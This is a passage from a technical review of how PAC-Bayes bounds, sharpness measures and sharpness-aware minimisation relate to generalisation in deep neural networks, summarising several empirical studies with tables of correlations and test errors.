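The results were similar on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where 1/α′² averaged 0.517 and the Gaussian score 0.319. When training on CIFAR-10 stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1, the average for 1/α′² fell by half, to 0.256, and the Gaussian score's fell to 0.243. The advantage of 1/α′² is therefore limited to networks that fit their training data very closely.

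Jiang and colleagues also asked whether a score still carries information about the gap when some of the settings are known. For pairs of networks, they measured how much knowing which one has the higher score reduces uncertainty about which one has the larger gap. For each score they took the smallest reduction over all choices of up to two known settings, which was 5.4% for 1/α′² and 2.3% for the Gaussian score. The result does not depend on whether a higher score goes with a larger or a smaller gap, so a bound based on spectral norms reached 3.6% even though it ranked the networks backwards for every setting.

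### The effect of the reference point

Jiang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks five times. The rows below compare the complete PAC-Bayes score with its parts, using results averaged over the five runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.005 for every row.

| Quantity used to rank the networks | Averaged rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared distance from initialisation, D² | −0.343 |
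| Squared length of the weights | 0.053 |
| 1/σ² | 0.355 |
| Score with zero as reference point | 0.366 |
| Score with w₀ as reference point | 0.069 |

Using the initial weights w₀ as the reference point makes the bound much smaller, but the score then hardly ranks the networks by how well they generalise. The score is roughly the squared distance from the reference point multiplied by 1/σ². The distance from w₀ ranks the networks backwards and 1/σ² ranks them correctly, so their effects largely cancel. With the origin as the reference point, the distance is the length of the weights, which is almost unrelated to the generalisation gap, so multiplying by it hardly changes the ranking given by 1/σ².

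The worst-case scores behave the same way. The average is 0.398 with zero as the reference point and 0.250 with w₀, while 1/α² alone averages 0.403. The complete magnitude-aware worst-case score, whose divergence is close to a count of the weights, averages −0.058 with zero as the reference point and −0.545 with w₀.

Distance from w₀ ranks the networks backwards, which is a problem for the idea that networks generalise well because they stay close to their starting point. Higher learning rates, for example, tended to reduce the gap, but the networks trained with them moved further from w₀. Weight decay could have explained the pattern, because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from w₀, but Jiang and colleagues found that the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it.

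In this study, the noise scale accounts for nearly all of the score's ability to rank networks by how well they generalise. The distance is still needed, because rescaling can change 1/σ² arbitrarily. But ordinary training within one family of networks may not produce differences in scale large enough for leaving out the distance to matter.

### Averages and worst cases

An average of 0.516 means the score orders 24% of the pairs wrongly. These errors could be spread evenly over all settings, or the score could always be right in 76% of settings and always wrong in the other 24%. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the score as an explanation. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by its worst performance on the cases it is meant to cover.

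They trained networks of a similar type with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and number of training examples, using ten random seeds for each. An "environment" is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of two blocks versus three. With ten seeds per combination, each environment has 100 pairs of networks. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs for which it wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more clearly. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error over all environments.

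Some generalisation gaps are too close to rank reliably with a finite test set. Dziugaite and colleagues kept a pair of networks only if a standard inequality showed that the measured order was right with probability above one half. With 10,000 test images, this removes pairs whose measured gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width remained. Filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures, so some of the errors in the unfiltered averages are due to noise.

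Dziugaite and colleagues compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that in at least one environment it always predicted the wrong direction, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training examples, but all of them had trouble with changes in depth. A few PAC-Bayes scores were reliable over part of the depth range. For example, 1/σ′² did well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

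On SVHN alone, many measures had a sign-error near zero in 90% of the environments. Among environments that varied depth, the PAC-Bayes score with zero as its reference point had a sign-error above 1% in only ten, all with the widest networks, the lowest learning rates and the smallest training set (6,250 examples). Among environments that varied width, its sign-error was above 1% in 16, all with the shallowest networks, higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 examples.

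Taking the worst case over thousands of environments is a strict standard, and a score can be useful without meeting it. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and give the support vector machine as an example. This linear classifier chooses the shortest weight vector for which every training example has an output of at least 1 in the right direction. A known bound on its error grows with the length of that vector, so multiplying the vector by 10 after training increases the bound without changing any prediction. The bound is informative only because training makes the length depend on how well separated the classes are, and it stops being informative if a later change removes that dependence.

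They also criticise the test with known settings that Jiang and colleagues used. The test fixes only two of the settings, so the others can still affect both the score and the gap. Fixing all of them would make the result zero by construction, so the test cannot establish a direct link.

The two studies disagree about depth on CIFAR-10. In the study by Dziugaite and colleagues, no measure did much better than chance on average, while Jiang and colleagues found correlations of 0.546 for the Gaussian score and 0.896 for 1/σ′². Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did, and the ranges of depth and width also differed. A score's success on one collection of networks is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even when the architecture and data set are nearly the same.

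### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

The scores that Jiang and colleagues tested combine noise tolerance and weight norm into one number. Cheng and colleagues ask whether these two quantities are poor guides to generalisation or whether combining them loses information. They keep the two numbers separate, so they don't have to choose a formula for combining them.

The test uses only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. For example, a network with a sharpness of 2 and a norm of 10 should have a smaller generalisation gap than one with a sharpness of 3 and a norm of 12. A network with a sharpness of 1 and a norm of 15 cannot be compared with either. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of usable pairs in which the network that should generalise better has the larger gap.

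They combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. One sharpness measure, the magnitude-aware Hessian trace, describes the effect of very small noise. Another measures the effect of large noise by adding noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and recording the average rise in training loss. Within each experiment they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept at least 24 networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They defined the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss, not as a difference in error.

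The table shows the contradiction rates for these two sharpness measures. Cheng and colleagues paired each with either the length of the weight vector or the function norm, their measure of the size of the network's outputs.

| Networks | Small noise, weight length | Large noise, weight length | Small noise, function norm | Large noise, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
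| ResNet18, no normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The noise scale mattered much more than the choice between average and worst-case curvature. For ResNet18 without normalisation layers, switching from small to large noise cut the wrong orderings from 49.5% to 3.4%. For VGG13 without normalisation, the two small-noise measures had similar rates of wrong orderings, 59.0% for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and 61.0% for the trace, while the large-noise counterpart of the largest eigenvalue had 5.6%.

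The size of the outputs probably explains why small noise fails in these networks. As in the earlier two-class example, larger outputs flatten the training loss without changing any prediction. They also raise the loss on test examples that the network gets wrong. Networks with larger outputs would then look flatter and have larger gaps in loss. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' regression on the ResNet18 networks without normalisation, in which lower curvature went with a larger gap. Output size may also explain part of the function norm's success, because that norm measures it directly. The norm's advantage might be smaller for the gap in error, which does not change when the outputs grow.

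### Is the formula at fault?

Cheng and colleagues can answer only part of their question with the contradiction rate. If one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, any formula that increases with both will give it the lower score, whether the formula is their product, their sum or the PAC-Bayes bound. A high contradiction rate means that no such formula can rank the networks well. A low rate means that a good formula may exist, but the test leaves out every pair on which such formulas disagree.

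For WideResNet without normalisation, between 28% and 51% of the usable pairs in the table are in the wrong order, and combining the sharpness and complexity measures differently cannot correct them. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would help or whether a third factor is missing.

For ResNet18 without normalisation, the improvement came from the larger noise, not from keeping the two numbers separate. Jiang and colleagues already used large noise, raising it until the training error reached 10%, so merging the two numbers is unlikely to be the only reason their correlations were lower.

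Another reason is the choice of settings. Cheng and colleagues did not vary dropout, depth or width within an experiment, and the Gaussian score of Jiang and colleagues did worst on dropout and width. Its correlations for batch size, learning rate and weight decay alone average 0.598, which corresponds to ordering about 80% of pairs correctly. Cheng and colleagues also pool all the networks in an experiment, so a single influential setting can dominate their rate, as depth did for the depth-only measure.

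Their regressions fit the generalisation gap with a weighted sum of sharpness and complexity. With large noise and weight length as the complexity measure, the best weighted sum explains 98% of the variance in the gap for ResNet18 and 68% for ResNet18 without normalisation. For the four pooled architectures it explains only 17%, compared with 88% when the function norm replaces weight length. When the pool also includes different optimisers, the sum with the function norm explains only 32%, although only 6.6% of its usable pairs are in the wrong order. In that pool, sharpness and the function norm order the networks well, but no single weighted sum of them fits the gaps well.

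These sums also have an advantage over a PAC-Bayes score, because Cheng and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the measured gaps of the same networks, whereas a theorem fixes the formula in advance. The two numbers are also not the two parts of one bound, because the noise is proportional to each weight's size, and the squared length of the weights is the divergence only when every weight has the same noise scale.

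The studies suggest that the formula is at fault when the reference point is w₀, because the noise scale ranks the networks fairly well but the distance from w₀ cancels out this ranking. For WideResNet without normalisation, and for widths above 128 units in the MNIST experiment, the measures themselves do not follow the generalisation gap.

### The shape of the curvature

Another response is to change what sharpness measures. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that generalisation depends on how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions in weight space, not on its average or its maximum. They take the Hessian of one layer and divide its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, by their sum. The results p_i add up to 1, like probabilities. The Rényi entropy of order α is

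H_α = ln( sum over i of p_i^α ) / (1 − α),

and the Rényi sharpness is −H_α. It is highest when a single direction has all the curvature and lowest when every direction has the same.

In the earlier example, network A has all its curvature in one direction, while network B has the same curvature in each of 10,000 directions. The Rényi sharpness is 0 for A and −ln 10,000 = −9.2 for B, so A is sharper by this measure, although B has the larger trace.

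Because of the division by the sum, multiplying all the curvatures by the same number does not change Rényi sharpness. Rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network has this effect on the curvatures, so it leaves the score unchanged. Rescaling single hidden units can change the score, because it multiplies the curvatures within a layer by different factors. The division also discards the overall steepness of the loss, so networks that tolerate very different amounts of noise can have the same Rényi sharpness.

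Zhang and colleagues report a strong and consistent correlation between Rényi sharpness and generalisation in a variety of experiments. They also prove two generalisation bounds that contain it, but these give little reason to expect such a correlation. For a layer with n weights, the entropy always lies between 0 and ln n, which is 13.8 for a million weights. One of the bounds contains

√( (−H_α/2 + ln(2√m/δ) + C) / (2(m − 1)) ),

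where C is a constant. With 50,000 examples, going from the most even spread of curvature to the most uneven can raise this term by at most 0.8 percentage points. In the other bound, the entropy appears in an exponent divided by n, so its effect for a large layer is smaller still. Any strong link between Rényi sharpness and the gap therefore has to come from the experiments, as it does for 1/α′².

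## Does the score react to harder data and to changes in training as test error does?

The ranking studies check whether a score moves in the same direction as the generalisation gap, but not how far. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis change one training choice at a time, with the data and architecture fixed, and check whether the score shifts when the test error hardly does. They also make the data harder and check whether the score rises with the test error.

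### Changing one training choice

The path norm reacts very differently from test error when the optimiser or learning rate changes. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added images. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

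The PAC-Bayes scores were steadier, but the optimiser still affected them. After the network fitted every training image, the scores kept rising under Adam and stayed flat under momentum SGD, while the test error barely changed under either. This may be because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's outputs grow, even when no training mistakes remain, and Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth.

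To compare measures, they define an instability score. It uses every pair of runs with the same architecture and data set whose test errors differ by at most 1 percentage point. For each pair, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the measure's two values, and the median of these differences is the spread. A spread of 0.69 (ln 2) means the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that perform almost equally well. The excess spread isolates the effect of the training settings by subtracting the median for pairs that differ only in their random seed from the median for pairs with different settings.

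The runs covered two data sets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), three convolutional architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The table gives medians over the six combinations of data set and architecture.

| Measure | Spread | Typical factor | Excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes score, from zero | 0.084 | 1.09 | 0.088 |
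| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes score, from w₀ | 0.103 | 1.11 | 0.114 |
| 1/σ′ | 0.238 | 1.27 | 0.284 |
| 1/σ | 0.419 | 1.52 | 0.503 |
| PAC-Bayes score, from zero | 0.516 | 1.68 | 0.638 |
| PAC-Bayes score, from w₀ | 0.965 | 2.62 | 1.066 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.92 | 1.18 |
| Distance from initialisation, D | 1.405 | 4.08 | 1.612 |

The PAC-Bayes scores here are square roots, like the complexity term, so a factor of 1.68 in the score corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in the squared length of the weights divided by σ². The score varies much more when measured from w₀, because D varies so much between equally good networks.

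A low spread does not prove that a measure is good. Zhang and Louis point out that the number of weights has a spread of zero but is a poor guide to generalisation. The complete magnitude-aware scores are probably steady because their divergence is little more than a count of the weights. The spread also doesn't account for how much a measure changes between good and bad networks. A factor of 1.68 would matter little if bad networks scored a hundred times higher.

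### Making the data harder

The zero-referenced score changes little with the difficulty of the data. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Test error was lowest on MNIST and fell fastest there with more examples, while it was highest on CIFAR-10 and fell slowest there. The score had almost the same value and slope on all three datasets, with either optimiser.

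They also trained on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With momentum SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the score stayed between about 12 and 13. With Adam at 0.001, it was around 8, falling slightly and then rising slightly as more labels were corrupted. It rose steadily only with Adam at 0.01, from about 3.6 to 4.7. The score was therefore much higher for clean labels under SGD than for the most corrupted labels under Adam.

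Another test used MNIST images whose pixels had been scrambled, with an independent random permutation for each image, which destroys almost everything a network could learn. The table compares a fully connected network and ResNet-50, each trained on 10,000 images.

| Network and optimiser | Test error, intact | Score, intact | Test error, scrambled | Score, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 3.3% | 1.53 | 49.7% | 2.23 |
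| Fully connected, Adam | 3.4% | 1.21 | 49.2% | 1.79 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 2.2% | 15.40 | 46.0% | 13.77 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 1.6% | 4.50 | 43.7% | 4.16 |

Scrambling raised the fully connected network's score by almost half but lowered ResNet-50's by about 10%. Changing ResNet-50's optimiser changed its score more than threefold. The score is the complexity term and exceeds 1 in every row, so it is vacuous as a limit on error.

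### Why the score might miss the difficulty

Zhang and Louis suspect that such scores measure the wrong thing, because a score computed from one set of trained weights mixes the effects of the optimiser and the choice of coordinates with whatever determines generalisation. Their experiments do not isolate a cause.

A more specific explanation, also untested, is that the length of the weights measured from zero comes largely from the random initial weights. In the earlier example, the initial weights had a length of 40 and training moved them by 10, for a squared length of about 1,700. If harder data doubled the movement to 20, D² would quadruple, but the squared length would rise only to 2,000, and the score would grow by about 8% at the same noise scale. The label experiments partly fit this explanation. Under Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the score measured from w₀ rose much more with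 corruption than the score measured from zero. But using w₀ as the reference point gave poor rankings of networks in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

The noise scale may not make up for this. The search for σ starts from a network that already fits its training data, whether those data are easy or hard. If the search stops at a training error of 10%, and 5% of the labels are wrong, noise can make the network lose every wrong label it memorised before that point. The examples that were hardest to fit would then have little influence on σ. If the ratio of weight length to noise scale hardly depends on the data, the score falls like 1/√m on every data set, which would explain the matching slopes.

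In contrast, Dziugaite and Roy's divergence was 39 times larger for random labels than for true ones. They measured it from w₀ and minimised the bound itself over the centre and all the noise scales, so a failure of the quick score does not show that every Gaussian bound has the same problem.

### The probability that random weights fit the data

Zhang and Louis favour the function-based bound from *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, whose divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits all m training examples. The ratio of posterior to prior is 1/p for every network that fits them, so the bound holds for a single network drawn from the posterior as well as for the average. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data and 1 − γ over the draw,

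−ln(1 − test error) < ( ln(1/p) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (m − 1).

The left-hand side is the familiar kl(0‖test error), because the training error is zero.

The probability p that a random network gets every training label right depends on how hard the data are. It equals the probability of getting the first label right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. On easy data, networks that fit the first few hundred examples mostly agree about the next one, so each further label adds little to ln(1/p). With two classes and random labels, each label adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on average, whatever the prior. The bound on test error is then at least about 50%, which is correct because no network can predict random labels better than chance.

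For the fully connected network on intact MNIST images, the bound was 14.2%, or a ln(1/p) of about 1,500 for 10,000 images. After scrambling, it was 53.2%, or about 7,600. The bound also rose smoothly with the share of corrupted labels, with slopes like those of the test error, and it ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly. The comparison with the PAC-Bayes score is slightly uneven, because Zhang and Louis computed this bound on two-class versions of the three data sets.

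The bound also reflects how well an architecture suits the data. Applying one fixed permutation to the pixels of every image left the fully connected network's bound at 14.2% and its test error near 3%. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related, the bound rose from 10.1% to 17.0% and the test error from about 2% to about 5%.

The estimate of p uses the Gaussian process approximation for very wide networks, in which the covariance between the outputs on two images depends only on the architecture, the prior and the images. For two classes, p is the probability that a Gaussian vector with one coordinate per training image has the right pattern of signs. This probability has no simple formula in general and needs a further approximation, so the published numbers are estimates of a bound.

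This method does not take the optimiser into account. On the permuted images, ResNet-50 had a test error of 6.0% with SGD and 4.6% with Adam, but the bound is 17.0% for both. The covariance is also fixed before training, whereas the hidden layers of a real network adapt to the data, so the bound does not change if this feature learning lowers the test error. Zhang and Louis accept both limitations and use the bound for calibration. They also discuss the objection that the bound may only measure how well the Gaussian process performs.

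### Must a score compare data sets?

A score used to choose among networks for one task does not need to distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason for comparing sharpness only within one loss surface. The usual intuition is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, so the shift should raise the loss only a little at a flat minimum. Changing the architecture, the training set or the share of wrong labels changes the surface, so the paper excludes such comparisons.

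The ResNet-50 results on MNIST give this reply some support. With intact, permuted or scrambled images, and with either stopping rule, Adam had both the lower test error and the lower score, though the score exaggerated the difference. But the reply only justifies using the score to choose between networks. A bound meant to explain generalisation also has to account for why the same architecture reaches 2% error on one task and 46% on another, and here the score does not.

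Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested sharpness under narrower conditions. Their main measure is the largest rise in loss on 256 training examples when each weight may change by a small fraction of its size, 0.2% in the ImageNet tests. They found neither a correlation with test error nor good generalisation among the flattest networks.

Among 56 vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) trained from scratch on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Among 72 networks based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not identify the best ImageNet classifiers, and the flatter networks consistently did worse on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, had errors from 45%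 to 95% on a test set with unusual sentence pairs, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Some of the ImageNet networks had not fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with networks whose training error was at most 1%. For ResNet-18, sharpness correlated well with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the ResNet-18 networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even among networks trained with the same augmentation.

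The learning rate partly explains this. Higher rates gave flatter networks, and they can help when a network trains from scratch. In fine-tuning, they overwrite pretrained features that would have helped on shifted data, so the flatter networks do worse on that data.

A simple model shows that the data also affect whether average or worst-case sharpness is the better guide to test error. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have average sharpness 1 and worst-case sharpness 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have average sharpness 2 and worst-case sharpness 0.5. Average sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is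 better if it uses many.

These experiments covered several sizes of disturbance and are strong evidence against flatness as a general predictor. They left out the distance term, so they do not test the complete PAC-Bayes score.

### Degraded test images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested PAC-Bayes scores, among other measures, on shifted data in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained nearly 13,000 convolutional networks of three kinds on CIFAR-10, computed each measure from the clean training data, and compared it with the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. The averaged rank correlations of the four PAC-Bayes scores with this gap ranged from −0.18 to 0.04, while plain sharpness reached 0.19 on corrupted images and 0.29 on perturbed ones.

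They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. The table gives the average regret, where a pick's regret is 0 if it has the smallest gap in its group and 1 if it has the largest. The main analysis kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Removing this cutoff gave 28 groups.

| Basis for the choice | Regret, with cutoff | Regret, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss under noise × distance from w₀ | 0.132 | 0.071 |
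| Plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise proportional to each weight | 0.330 | 0.412 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| PAC-Bayes, basic version | 0.556 | 0.582 |
| PAC-Bayes, using weight length | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| PAC-Bayes, using distance from w₀ | 0.659 | 0.275 |

Three of the four PAC-Bayes scores chose worse than chance with the cutoff, but only the basic version did without it. The cutoff matters because the target is a gap, and a badly trained network can have a small gap but low accuracy on every kind of image. Such a network may also have moved little from w₀, which would give it a low score and could explain the large improvement in the last row. A network with a loss of 0.01 can misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training examples, so with the cutoff a small gap means high accuracy on the degraded images.

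The poor results are probably due partly to how Nakai and colleagues built the scores. They appear to have fixed the noise in advance instead of searching for the largest noise that each network tolerates. The score based on weight length had exactly the same correlations as weight length alone, so the noise did not affect its ranking. The best selector in the table multiplies the rise in loss under noise by the distance from initialisation, which are the two quantities in the PAC-Bayes bound. However, its advantage over plain sharpness is within the uncertainty when the cutoff applies.

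## Does training a network to have a lower score help?

Foret and colleagues trained networks to have lower sharpness scores using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method they derived from a PAC-Bayes bound. SAM reduced test error on many image tasks, but the bound explains little of the improvement.

### From the bound to the worst case

The proof starts from the Gaussian bound with a prior centred at zero. Under the assumption, mentioned earlier, that noise does not lower the test loss on average, the bound also covers the trained weights w:

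test loss at w ≤ average training loss under noise + complexity term.

The last step replaces the average with a maximum. With probability at least 1 − 1/√m, the noise vector is shorter than ρ = σ(√d + √(ln m)). A draw inside this radius cannot have a higher loss than the worst point within it. If the loss is at most 1, the rare longer draws add at most 1/√m, or 0.0045 for 50,000 examples. Apart from a factor close to 1 and some small terms, the result is

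test loss at w ≤ highest training loss within distance ρ of w + √( ( d·ln(1 + |w|²/ρ²) + 4·ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1) ),

where |w| is the length of the weight vector. Tidying up the constants also doubles the complexity term.

Replacing the average with the maximum can only loosen the bound, and it can do so by a large factor. In the quadratic approximation, random noise of length ρ raises the loss by ρ²/2 times the average curvature, T/d, while the worst change of that length raises it by ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) reports training a language model with 23.9 million weights, whose largest curvature was 10.6 and whose Hessian trace was about 4,900. Its average curvature was therefore about 0.0002, so the worst-case increase in loss is more than 50,000 times the average increase.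 The theorem therefore supports minimising average sharpness at least as strongly as minimising the worst-case sharpness that SAM targets.

The bound also gives no guarantee for realistic networks. Foret and colleagues note that its right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever |w| is larger than ρ·√(e^(4m/d) − 1). For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this threshold is 0.47ρ. At their default of ρ = 0.05, the weight vector would need a norm below 0.024, but its norm in the earlier example was about 41.

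Foret and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation. Because the exact complexity term depends on details of the proof, they replace it with λ|w|², which is ordinary weight decay. SAM then minimises the highest training loss within distance ρ of the current weights, plus this penalty.

### Two gradients per step

Finding the worst point exactly is too expensive, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. Each update has four parts:

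1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move from w to w + ρg/|g|, the point at distance ρ where the loss rises fastest to first order.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

The exact gradient also includes second-order terms that account for how the uphill step changes with w. Foret and colleagues drop these terms to save time, and including them increased the test error.

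An example with a single weight shows why SAM avoids steep valleys. Let the loss be 50w², the learning rate 0.01 and ρ = 0.05. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM computes its gradient 0.05 further uphill, so it overshoots the minimum and jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, with a loss of 0.125 at both points. In a valley a hundred times flatter, with loss 0.5w², SAM settles to within 0.0005 of the minimum.

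### The results on images

The table shows test errors from 2020. SAM computes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary CIFAR runs train for twice as many passes through the data and kept the better result. The ImageNet rows show each method's best result from training for up to 400 passes.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
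| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels corrupted | ResNet-32 | 73.8% | 22.1% |

The 10.3% error on CIFAR-100 was a record for training without extra data. SAM also found flatter minima, as intended. In one WideResNet, it lowered the largest curvature from about 24 to 1.0.

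SAM has the same rescaling problem because its radius ρ is fixed. In 2021, Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed an adaptive version that divides the change in each weight by the weight's size before measuring the distance. The uphill step for weight i is then proportional to w_i²·g_i instead of g_i. As with magnitude-aware noise, the result is the same for both versions of the toy network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) point out in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this fixes the rescaling problem but leaves the loss sensitive to the overall scale of the weights. According to Singh and colleagues, some variants of this kind have slightly improved results on image tasks.

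### Does the bound explain why SAM works?

If the bound explained SAM's success, adding random noise to the weights during training should work at least as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100: no change to the weights, random noise, the worst change for the whole training set, and the worst change for each batch of 128 examples. Only the last gave a substantial improvement.

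The bound ranks the methods in the opposite order. Each batch has its own worst change to the weights, so the average of the batches' highest losses is at least as large as the highest loss that a single change can cause on the whole training set. A bound adapted to small batches would therefore be the loosest, yet computing the worst change on small batches works best. Foret and colleagues had also found that smaller groups of examples gave better generalisation.

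A more accurate search for the worst point does not help either. When Foret and colleagues took five uphill steps instead of one on CIFAR-10, their estimate of sharpness rose from 0.17 to 2.26, but test error stayed at 2.77%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that small groups still helped in networks without batch normalisation, so the benefit is not a side effect of it. They suggest that the small-group objective leads gradient descent to better solutions, and prove this for a class of problems with simple linear networks.

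Flatness alone does not explain the benefit of SAM. In one set of experiments, a network trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained normally with batches of 128, but its test error was higher (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). All of these networks had zero training error and the same weight decay.

Wen and colleagues studied a problem where they could identify the flattest networks exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM with one example per batch.

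| Network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM's network generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

With bias terms, a network can memorise the data by giving each training example its own hidden unit, which is inactive for every other input. This network outputs zero for all unseen inputs but is one of the flattest. For the squared loss at zero training error, the Hessian trace is proportional to the squared length of the output's gradient, summed over the training examples, so it does not depend on the network's behaviour on other inputs. A network with four active units that computes the correct label for every input is equally flat.

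SAM found a flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that network generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, the flattest networks again include both ones that generalise well and ones that generalise badly, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have determined which of them SAM found. However, these are small networks on an artificial task.

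### Minimising the bound itself

Training can also minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly, as Dziugaite and Roy did on MNIST. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Tuning-free Generalization*, extended this to deep networks and the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit. Capping the loss would allow the standard theorem, but they found that this slowed training and left the training accuracy very low. They use a bound with the objective

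average training loss under noise + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/(γm) + γK,

where K limits how heavy the upper tail of the loss is for networks drawn from the prior, and γ is a number between 0.5 and 10. Training adjusts the centre of the posterior, a noise scale for each weight, γ and the prior's variances. The prior stays centred at the initial weights, so the divergence acts as weight decay towards w₀ instead of towards zero.

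The correction for fitting the prior to the training data is about k/(0.5m) times a logarithm, where k is the number of adjustable prior variances and m is the number of training examples. With one variance per layer, 20 layers and 50,000 examples, k/(0.5m) is 0.0008. The logarithm grows slowly with the size of the network.

Minimising the bound alone left errors on the training set, so a second stage holds the noise scales fixed and minimises only the noisy training loss. Predictions then use the central weights without noise. The theorem covers only the noisy network from the first stage, so the evidence for the final network is its test accuracy. The table compares its test error with that of stochastic gradient descent, without data augmentation. For each network and data set, Zhang and colleagues tried 38 combinations of settings for the ordinary methods and ran their own method once.

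| Network | CIFAR-10, tuned SGD | CIFAR-10, bound | CIFAR-100, tuned SGD | CIFAR-100, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 33.1% | 32.9% |
| VGG19 | 9.8% | 9.5% | 35.5% | 37.7% |
| ResNet18 | 10.1% | 10.7% | 36.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet34 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 26.0% | 27.8% |

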